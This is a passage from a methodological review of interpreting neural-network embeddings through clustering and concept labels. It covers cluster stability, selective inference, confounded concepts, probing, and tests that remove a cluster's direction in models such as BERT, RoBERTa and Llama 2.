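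These four clusters make up 44% of the text, so leaving out their members would change every base rate. Suppose nouns make up 25% of the full text and none of them are in these four clusters. Without the clusters, nouns would make up 25/56, or 45%. A cluster that is 90% nouns would then have an enrichment of 2.0 instead of 3.6, even if its members stayed the same.

### Testing whether clusters are stable

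K-means always returns the number of clusters the user specifies, whether or not the data contain any groups. Repeating the clustering with different random starts shows how much the result depends on chance. The adjusted Rand index is a common way to compare two runs. The plain Rand index is the share of all pairs of points on which the runs agree, either by putting both points in one cluster or by keeping them apart. The adjusted version corrects for chance, so 1 means identical clusters and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

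K-means can converge to either a left-right split or a bottom-top split of the rectangle's four corners. The two splits agree on only two of the six pairs of corners, the diagonal ones, which both splits separate. The Rand index is therefore 2/6 = 0.33. The Rand index expected by chance is 0.56, so the adjusted Rand index is (0.33 − 0.56)/(1 − 0.56) = −0.5.

*Clozing the Gap* (2026) used this index to compare five runs of k-means on the vocabulary of GPT-2. Agreement was far above chance for every number of clusters but declined as the number grew, so choosing the most stable solution may favour a small number of clusters. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) ran k-means from 30 random starts for each number of clusters from 2 to 10, excluded solutions with very small clusters, and chose the smallest number among those tied for stability. This rule is reasonable for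 a brief summary but would be a poor way to find the hundreds of word groups in a language model.

K-means can produce the same clusters in nearly every run even when the boundary between them is arbitrary. For example, it will cut a long, continuous cloud of points across the middle, although there is no gap there. Descriptions can also stay the same when cluster membership changes. If two clusters of nouns exchange half of their members between runs, the Rand index falls while both remain 100% nouns. It therefore helps to check the concept frequencies directly, by matching each cluster to the one it overlaps most in every other run and reporting the range of frequencies.

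*Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026) checks how much a clustering result depends on the random start. The researchers sorted 1,625 samples of step-by-step reasoning from Qwen3 language models into four clusters, then assigned 251 samples from another model, R1-Distill, to the same clusters. One cluster received 82.9% of the new samples. When they repeated the clustering from 50 random starts, the same cluster was the largest in 42 runs, and the largest cluster's share ranged from 71.3% to 82.1%.

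They also kept the original clusters and resampled the 251 new samples 10,000 times, which gave a 95% interval of 76.9% to 86.5%. Some of the random starts gave values below that interval. Resampling with fixed clusters leaves out the uncertainty about the clusters, so an interval for a concept frequency should come from repeating the whole procedure. For the lung data, that means drawing ten images with replacement, clustering their patches again, finding the cluster most like K2, and recording how much of it is malignant.

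Another test is to make small changes to the settings or the inputs. *HiMaCon* (2025) gradually changed the distance within which an algorithm treats embeddings of robot actions as neighbours, and took a smooth decline in the number of clusters as a sign of stability. A pathologist's description of clusters should also hold if the grid of patches shifts by a few pixels. Specht and colleagues used a single random seed, but their study offers indirect evidence of stability. They clustered every layer separately, and for nearly all layers the most similar clustering came from an adjacent layer, which would be unlikely if the clusters were mostly accidental.

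### Statistical tests after clustering

Whether a test is valid depends on what information the clustering algorithm used. Utkin and colleagues formed their clusters without the diagnoses, so shuffling the diagnoses among the images leaves the clusters unchanged. If diagnosis were unrelated to the embeddings, every arrangement of the diagnoses would be equally likely. The p-value for K2 is therefore valid, provided that the shuffle keeps the patches of each image together, even if K2 is an arbitrary piece of a continuous cloud. A low p-value is evidence that malignant patches are unusually common in K2, but not that K2 is a separate group.

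The labels can also enter earlier, through training, as in the study by Hawasly and colleagues. A significant result might then show only that the training worked.

#### Testing the features that formed the clusters

Suppose an analyst draws 100 numbers from a single bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then uses k-means to split them into two clusters. The split falls near 0, giving clusters with means of about −0.8 and 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6 each. An ordinary test would put these means 13 standard errors apart, a highly significant difference, even though all the numbers came from one group. The test gives this result because it assumes the clusters were fixed in advance, but k-means chose them to be different.

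In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) demonstrated this with 2,000 simulated data sets, each with 100 points from one normal distribution. The ordinary test produced far too many low p-values. The same happened when they formed clusters from one half of the data, assigned each point in the other half to the cluster of its nearest neighbours, and tested only the second half. In the one-dimensional example, new numbers would also go to the left or right cluster according to their sign, so the two cluster averages would again be about −0.8 and 0.8.

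Gao and colleagues solve this by comparing the observed difference only with differences that would have led to the same clusters. In one of their examples, the centres of two clusters are 4 units apart. They calculated that the algorithm would still form these clusters if the centres were moved to any distance of 2.8 or more. The p-value is then the probability of a distance of at least 4 among distances of at least 2.8, instead of among all distances. This gives the correct rate of false alarms, though the test can miss real differences more often.

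The method assumes that the points are independent and normally distributed with the same spread in every direction. Patches from the same image would violate this assumption. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (Chen and Gao, 2023) extends the method to individual coordinates and to k-means, and *Selective inference for multiple pairs of clusters after K-means clustering* (2024) covers several pairs of clusters at once.

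Some concepts fall between labels and features. Brightness, for example, is not a coordinate of a patch's embedding, but the embedding almost certainly contains it because an autoencoder can't reconstruct the patch without it. If two clusters differ in brightness, a shuffle test would correctly find that brightness is related to the embeddings, as expected, but it would not show that bright and dark patches form separate groups.

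#### Clusters compared with concept regions

The same problem affects how *In Search of Meaning* (Bíla and Farkaš, 2025) compares human concepts with clusters in networks that classify handwritten digits. Bíla and Farkaš trained classifiers with curved boundaries on the embeddings, some to recognise whether a digit had a given concept and others to recognise whether it belonged to a given cluster. The classifiers were more accurate for clusters than for concepts, and accuracy for both rose towards the network's output.

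Bíla and Farkaš attribute the higher accuracy for clusters to the members of a cluster lying close together. This would be true of any clustering, even one that split a single bell curve into two halves, which a classifier could separate almost perfectly. So the higher accuracy is no reason to think that the clusters represent the network better than the human concepts do. The accuracy for concepts is more informative, because nothing guaranteed that digits with the same concept would lie in one region. The study is a short pilot on one simple collection of images.

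#### Choosing the clustering by the labels

An analyst who tries several numbers of clusters and reports the one that best matches the concepts is using the labels to choose the clustering. If the labels were noise and the analyst tried eight numbers with independent results, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 34%. Clusterings of the same data are related, so the true chance would be lower, but it would still exceed 5%. Alignment with concepts is an especially bad guide to the number of clusters because very small clusters match concepts easily.

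One remedy is to repeat the whole search for every shuffle of the labels and compare the best real result with the best shuffled ones. Another is to split the data by image. The analyst uses the labels of one half to choose the number of clusters, then assigns the patches of the other half to those clusters and counts their concept values. Splitting failed for Gao and colleagues, but it works here because the labels in the second half don't affect which patches belong to which cluster.

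## Whether a concept frequency explains the model

Researchers often use concept frequencies to support claims about the model itself. Utkin and colleagues write that a high frequency implies that the embeddings in a cluster mainly have that concept value, so a program can highlight the parts of an image that show it. By that rule, the program would highlight K1 as homogeneous nodule, since 79% of its patches have that label, although K1 is background. Dalvi and colleagues went further when they found "housekeeper" and "Nanny" in one cluster and concluded that BERT associates such jobs with women. An argument from a frequency to a claim of this kind needs four premises:

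1. The concept value v is over-represented in the cluster.
2. The cluster is a real unit of the model's representation, not an arbitrary piece of it.
3. The members lie together because of v, not because of something that accompanies v.
4. The model's output depends on whatever brings the members together.

If all four are true, the model represents v and uses it. Counting can show at most that v is over-represented, and sometimes it can't show that much. For example, the high frequency of spicules in K2 could be due to chance.

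### Clusters without gaps between them

Embeddings can be shown to contain information about v even when the clusters are arbitrary pieces of a continuous cloud. If v is reliably more common on one side of an arbitrary cut, the embeddings vary with v, much as the height of mercury varies with temperature without falling into groups. The stronger claim that a model has a category for v requires clusters that are stable and separated by gaps.

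### Concepts that accompany each other

"Spicules" has the highest enrichment in K2, but this doesn't show that the autoencoder groups patches by their spicules. In the lung data, the 24 patches labelled "malignant" are exactly the patches labelled "spicules" or "necrosis". The descriptions "malignant" and "spicules or necrosis" therefore have the same count in every possible cluster, so concept counts can't show which of them, if either, the autoencoder uses.

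The autoencoder receives only pixels, so a diagnosis can affect the clusters only through a visible feature. That feature could as easily be the nodule's size as its spicules.

#### Holding a second concept fixed

The usual way to separate two concepts is to stratify, which means comparing only inputs that have the same value of one of them. Suppose a hospital has 100 malignant and 100 benign patches, and one of its scanners produced 80 of the malignant patches and 20 of the benign ones. A cluster consists of 50 of that scanner's patches, 40 of them malignant. The cluster is 80% malignant, compared with 50% of all the patches, so its enrichment is 1.6. But 80% of the scanner's patches are also malignant, so the enrichment among them is only 1. The scanner therefore accounts for all of the cluster's association with cancer.

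The same comparison for K2 is less helpful.

| Held fixed | Share of patches in K2 | Concepts that still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 5 of 16 malignant, 0 of 16 benign | Diagnosis and Contour |
| Grainy | 2 of 8 malignant, 0 of 8 benign | Diagnosis and Inclusion |
| Malignant | 5 of 16 with spicules, 2 of 8 grainy | Contour and Inclusion |
| Benign | 0 of 8 smooth, 0 of 8 grainy | Contour |

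The grainy patches show that a grainy contour alone is not enough to put a patch in K2. Among malignant patches, those from images with spicules are only slightly more likely to be in K2 than the grainy ones (31% versus 25%), which is evidence against spicules being the whole explanation. But each of the first three comparisons changes two concepts at once, and the fourth involves no patches from K2.

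Two diagnoses, three contours and two inclusions make 12 combinations, but the data contains only four. More images of those four types would make the percentages more precise but would not help decide between the explanations. A few images of benign nodules with spicules would help more, because if their spiculated patches fell in K2, malignancy could not be what the patches in K2 have in common.

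#### Matched test inputs

An analyst can also create the missing combinations by making matched pairs, which are inputs that differ in only one property. This is fairly easy with text. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) had BERT fill in the missing verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door". The verb has to agree with "boy", but "keys" is closer to the gap. Suppose the embeddings of such gaps form a cluster in which 90% of the subjects are singular. In ordinary text a singular subject often has another singular noun near it, so either noun could explain the cluster. Changing "boy" to "boys", "keys" to "key", or both gives four sentences including the original, and the analyst can check which change moves the embedding to another cluster.

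Changing only one thing in an image is hard. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used artificial images of black squares and rectangles, aligned with the patches, so that they could delete an object without altering anything else. Erasing the spicules from a real scan could leave traces of the editing that the autoencoder might also encode, so an analyst would need to make similar edits to an irrelevant part of the image for comparison.

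An embedding can also move a long way without crossing a cluster boundary, or cross one after a tiny change. The distance each embedding moves is therefore worth reporting along with the cluster it ends up in.

#### Concepts missing from the list

Stratifying is possible only if the accompanying concept was recorded. If nobody had recorded the scanner, "malignant" would have remained the best description of the cluster in the example above. Some value on the list always has the highest enrichment, so the method always produces a description, even when the true common property is not on the list.

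*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) gives examples of what a short list can miss. After language models were fine-tuned to label parts of speech, between 83% and 87% of the clusters in the last layer matched a single tag at a 90% threshold. One cluster that did not match contained words such as "Sweden" and "Swedish", which are a mix of proper nouns and adjectives but are clearly all about countries. A match with a tag can also hide differences between clusters. For one input that two models labelled correctly, the relevant cluster in XLM-RoBERTa was large and included many words about finance, while the one in RoBERTa was small and consisted mostly of units of measurement.

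Showing an expert members and non-members of a cluster can reveal a missing concept, but only one the expert can recognise. Feldhus and Kopf add that a description can only refer to properties that occur in the data, which limits what anyone can find.

### Information that a model does not use

Even if a cluster forms because its members have spicules, the model may not use spicules in its predictions. For example, embeddings might have two coordinates, x and y, where y is 1 for patches with spicules and −1 for all others. A clustering algorithm could use y to separate the two groups perfectly. But if the model predicts "malignant" when x is above 5, changing y would never change the prediction.

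Researchers have debated this question mostly in connection with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's embeddings. A successful probe shows that the embeddings contain information about the property, but not that the model uses it. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, an embedding can hold information left over from earlier processing that the model no longer uses. A concept frequency has the same limitation because it also measures an association between labels and embeddings.

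In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) proposed removing the information and checking whether the model gets worse at its task. They trained a probe to predict a grammatical property from BERT's embeddings, deleted the directions the probe relied on, and repeated this until new probes did no better than always guessing the most common value. They then passed the altered embeddings to the part of BERT that predicts words, which was 94% accurate before any removal.

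| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
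| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could find where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not harm BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the phrase boundary result shows that BERT can contain information it doesn't need for this task. However, BERT could see the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid them, accuracy was 57.7% before any removal, and removing phrase boundaries lowered it by about one percentage point, slightly more than removing random directions did.

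Huang and Chang found a similar mismatch in image patches. They trained a vision transformer, a model that processes an image as a sequence of patches, to count the objects in artificial images. To test what it used, they copied the embedding of a patch from one image into the model's processing of another image with a different number of objects. In the final layers, a probe could predict the total number of objects with over 90% accuracy from the embedding of a single patch that contained an object, but copying that embedding did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes were much less accurate, but copying an embedding could change the answer from 1 to 2.

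The model's design explains part of this result. A vision transformer of this kind computes its answer from a separate summary vector, so the patches no longer affect the answer once that vector contains the necessary information. Clusters of final-layer patches could therefore have very high frequencies for "three objects" without affecting the count, while clusters from the middle layers could affect it even if they look uninformative.

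#### Used for which output?

There is a theoretical reply to the idea that information can go unused. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, consider the final embedding f(x), from which a language model predicts the word that follows a text x. They assume that hidden concepts z₁, z₂ and so on generate both the text and the next word, and prove that approximately

f(x) ≈ A × [log p(z₁ | x), log p(z₂ | x), …] + b

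where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. Texts with similar concept probabilities then have similar embeddings, which is a reason to expect clusters to have something to do with concepts. The result requires the text to leave almost no doubt about the concepts, and the distribution of the concepts to differ very little from one next word to another. The concepts in the theorem are also whatever generated the text, and they need not appear on any linguist's list.

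A third condition of the theorem is that the vectors the model uses to score possible next words point in enough different directions. This implies that any change to f(x) alters the relative probability of at least two words. Strictly, then, the model uses everything in this final embedding. But those two words may be irrelevant to the analyst's question. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tested cases in which a language model chose the wrong candidate, and a probe of the final layer still identified the right one 73.9% of the time, against about 2% by chance. The final layer often contained the right answer, but this information did not influence the model's choice enough. A claim that a model uses a concept should therefore specify which output the concept affects.

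FI-CBL computes its diagnosis with a formula that combines the cluster counts, not with its autoencoder, so the diagnosis certainly depends on the clusters. However, the method predicts each concept separately. If someone deleted every Contour label, the example lung image with two patches in K1 and two in K3 would still have a 0.968 probability of being benign. Unless an expert adds a rule that connects the concepts, it is wrong to say that FI-CBL classifies an image as malignant because it has spicules, however often they occur in K2.

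### Removing a cluster's direction

Two papers led by Xuemin Yu apply the removal test to clusters. The 2024 paper introduces LACOAT (latent concept attribution). This method groups a model's embeddings into clusters by hierarchical merging, finds the parts of an input that contributed most to a prediction, and presents the clusters they belong to as an explanation. For a task such as judging whether a film review is positive, the model's prediction is computed from one vector that summarizes the text. The test subtracts the mean of the relevant cluster from this vector and checks whether the prediction changes. As a control, the researchers subtracted random vectors of the same length.

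| Task for RoBERTa | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Answers changed | Answers changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that the clusters are crucial to the model's decisions. They suspect that the effect was smaller in the third task because that task requires reasoning over more than one sentence, which spreads the relevant information over several clusters.

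In the 2026 paper, Yu and colleagues tested a newer method, vector-quantised latent concepts (VQLC). A small network transforms each embedding and assigns it to the nearest of 400 learned vectors, and the embeddings with the same assignment form a cluster. Instead of subtracting the cluster's mean c from the summary vector h, they removed the part of h that points in the direction of c, by orthogonal projection:

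h′ = h − [(h · c) / (c · c)] × c

Here h · c is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. If h is (3, 4) and c points along the first axis, h′ is (0, 4). The main measure is the change in the model's confidence in its answer. The table gives this change for AG News, a task of sorting news articles into four topics. The share of answers that changed is in brackets.

| Model | VQLC | K-means | LACOAT |
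|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.726 (87.5%) | 0.718 (82.7%) | 0.722 (82.9%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.195 (19.6%) | 0.203 (20.4%) | 0.196 (19.0%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.028 (35.4%) | 0.010 (35.0%) | 0.026 (35.0%) |

More than a third of Llama 2's answers changed, so the model seems to depend on the clusters more than the figure of 0.028 suggests. A drop that small could change many answers if the model gave every topic a low probability. For example, if the first choice had a probability of 0.04 and the second 0.03, a drop of 0.028 in the first would reverse their order. It is safer to report both measures.

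The choice of clusters mattered little compared with the choice of model. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on the topic labels, whereas Llama 2 and Qwen worked from a prompt, so RoBERTa's summary vector probably contained little besides the topic. Similarly, the LACOAT study found that 95% of RoBERTa's last-layer clusters for film reviews consisted almost entirely of positive or almost entirely of negative texts. Removing the mean of any such cluster is likely to remove the sentiment. The test then shows that the answer depends on the sentiment, as expected, rather than on the narrower theme that distinguishes the cluster from others of the same class.

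#### What a random control leaves out

The VQLC paper compares the three methods with each other but not with removing a random direction. Its figures can therefore be used to rank the methods, but not to tell how much of the change would come from removing an arbitrary direction. Removing a random direction would probably have changed very little. RoBERTa's embeddings have 768 coordinates, so projecting out a random direction removes on average 1/768, or 0.13%, of a vector's squared length. Projecting out the cluster's mean removes 81% if the vector has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with that mean.

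That difference is also why beating a random control proves little. Suppose the model that answers "malignant" when x is above 5 has two clusters, with means at (10, 1) and (10, −1). Only y distinguishes the clusters, and y doesn't affect the model's answer. Removing the first cluster's mean direction from a member at (10, 1) still gives (0, 0) and changes the answer, because the mean includes the large x coordinate that both clusters share. In a realistic space of hundreds of coordinates, removing a random direction would hardly affect x, so the comparison would wrongly suggest that the model uses whatever defines the cluster.

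LACOAT's control has a similar weakness, even though its random vectors have the right length. Subtracting a cluster's mean from one of its members cancels most of that member, while subtracting a random vector keeps the original content and adds noise. This problem is probably serious, since the LACOAT paper mentions that embeddings in the higher layers tend to be highly anisotropic, meaning they point in similar directions.

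Two changes would help. The first is to remove the mean of a different cluster as a control, ideally one with the same predicted class. In the example, removing the direction of (10, −1) turns (10, 1) into about (0.2, 2.0) and also changes the answer, which shows the mistake. The second is to remove only the difference between the cluster's mean and the mean of everything else. In the example, that difference is (0, 2), and removing its direction leaves (10, 0), so the answer correctly stays the same.

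*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) used such differences to repeat part of the BERT study. Removing grammatical relations this way lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 79.5%, while removing as many random directions left it at 94.0%. The original procedure, which deletes hundreds of directions, lowered accuracy to 8.7%, but deleting as many random directions lowered it further, to 4.7%. Most of the damage in the earlier test of grammatical relations therefore came from deleting so much of the embedding.

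They also found that removing information about broad parts of speech mostly affected the prediction of function words such as determiners and conjunctions. It had no effect on verbs and little on nouns. Dalvi and colleagues had left grammatical words out of their clusters, so the many clusters that matched "noun" or "verb" may concern the words for which this information matters least. This is only a hint, because the accuracies seem to rest on about 120 nouns, and on about 50 words or fewer for most other parts of speech.

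VQLC's test removes the direction of the vector c, which is an average of the small network's outputs, not of RoBERTa's embeddings. The researchers designed the network to stay close to the original space, but nothing guarantees that the same direction has the same meaning in both. In VQLC's favour, the removal changed 87.5% of RoBERTa's answers on AG News, compared with the 75% that would have changed if it had merely reduced every answer to one fixed topic and the four topics were equally common.

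Comparisons with sparse autoencoders in the same paper show that the results depend heavily on the method of removal. For Qwen on AG News, the researchers grouped texts by their most active feature. Removing the group's average embedding changed 38.8% of the answers, but switching off the feature itself changed only 0.6%. For Google's Gemma 3, removing the average embedding changed 1.9% and switching off the feature changed 18.2%. Some of the effect of switching off a feature may come from reconstruction errors, because the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original embedding.

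#### Removing one property and nothing else

A direction that is also related to the concept is a harder control than a random one. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) studied a probe that recognises true statements from the embeddings of Gemma 2 9B. The model had instructions to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The researchers ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how closely they matched the probe, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responded to them. They then removed features high on both lists, features high only on the probe's list, and random features.

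Removing the features on both lists changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features only on the probe's list changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe's features would have looked important if compared only with the random ones. The gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5% when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and four went the other way, so removal biased the model towards "False" without making it more honest.

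Concepts that occur together complicate interventions too. If nearly all spiculated nodules in the data are malignant, a direction that represents spicules will also represent malignancy, and removing it will remove both. Canby and colleagues measure how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property (completeness) and how little it changes other properties (selectivity). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, so an intervention that does nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity. Every method they tried on BERT traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable in every layer. Methods that replaced a property's value, for example by making a singular subject look plural, were far more reliable than methods that removed the property.

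Elazar and colleagues check for unintended damage by adding the correct labels back to the altered embeddings and retraining the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing property is enough to explain the drop in accuracy. Accuracy recovered for parts of speech but reached only 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the removal had destroyed something else. The check slightly overstates recovery, because adding labels and retraining improved even intact embeddings by three to four percentage points.

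If removing a concept's direction changes nothing, the result is also inconclusive, because the model may encode the same information in another direction or in a form that a linear projection cannot remove.

### Frequencies as descriptions and hypotheses

Much of this criticism does not apply if an analyst claims only that 71% of the patches in K2 come from images with spicules. That claim is true whether or not K2 is a natural group and whatever the autoencoder does with it. It can help a doctor decide which clusters to look at, and FI-CBL can use the counts to predict labels without an explanation of why they differ between clusters. A correct description can also be informative without identifying a cause. For example, if a cluster turns out to contain one scanner's images, the hospital has learned something important about its data.

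A frequency can also suggest what to test next, as when the prostate study drew pathologists' attention to stroma. A hypothesis should be judged by whether it does better than the alternatives, and associations do quite well by that standard. In the study by Tiwari and colleagues, two of the 16 features that best matched the probe were also among the 16 that most affected the model's answer, whereas random choice would have produced 0.02 on average. Choosing 16 features by both their activity and their match with the probe gave a set whose removal changed 17.6% of the answers, compared with 6.1% for match alone.

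This defence covers only the modest claim. If an analyst introduces a frequency as a description but then writes that the model "looks for" spicules, the second claim still depends on the other premises.

### What people conclude from a description

Few studies have checked whether concept descriptions lead people to correct conclusions about a model. Feldhus and Kopf report that researchers who study the inner workings of models use human evaluation less than those in neighbouring fields, and that most automatic measures still test only correlation.

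In the LACOAT study, four annotators examined 50 predictions along with the relevant clusters and ChatGPT's descriptions of what the cluster and the input had in common. According to their consolidated ratings, the cluster helped them understand the prediction in 44 cases, including 17 of the 22 in which the model was wrong, and never hindered them. The description helped with 16 of the 28 correct predictions but only one of the wrong ones.

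For wrong predictions, the text mostly said that the input and the cluster were unrelated. Most annotators considered this a hindrance, though it could have been a useful warning of an error. Ratings of helpfulness therefore don't measure whether people understood the model. The researchers also noticed that if they gave ChatGPT the model's answer, it wrote an explanation connecting the cluster to that answer even when the answer was wrong, so they withheld it. The user study of CodeBERT's clusters did not include this precaution.

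The VQLC study used three language models as judges instead of people. The judges saw 50 texts for each of 12 combinations of model and task, along with the model's predictions, and ranked the clusters from VQLC, K-means and LACOAT as explanations. VQLC had the best average rank in eight combinations. But removing the best-ranked method's clusters had the largest effect on the model's confidence in only three combinations, compared with an average of four if the method were picked at random. For Llama 2 on AG News, the judges clearly preferred the K-means clusters, whose removal had the smallest effect. Many of the differences in confidence were tiny, so these results do not prove that the judges were wrong, but they do suggest that a convincing explanation does not always identify a direction that influences the model.

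A more direct test would be to have people predict the model's answers to new inputs, including some that have the concept value without what usually accompanies it, such as a benign nodule with spicules. One group would see the correct description of a cluster, another the description of a different cluster, and a third no description. Feldhus and Kopf describe an automated version in which a language model makes the predictions instead of people.
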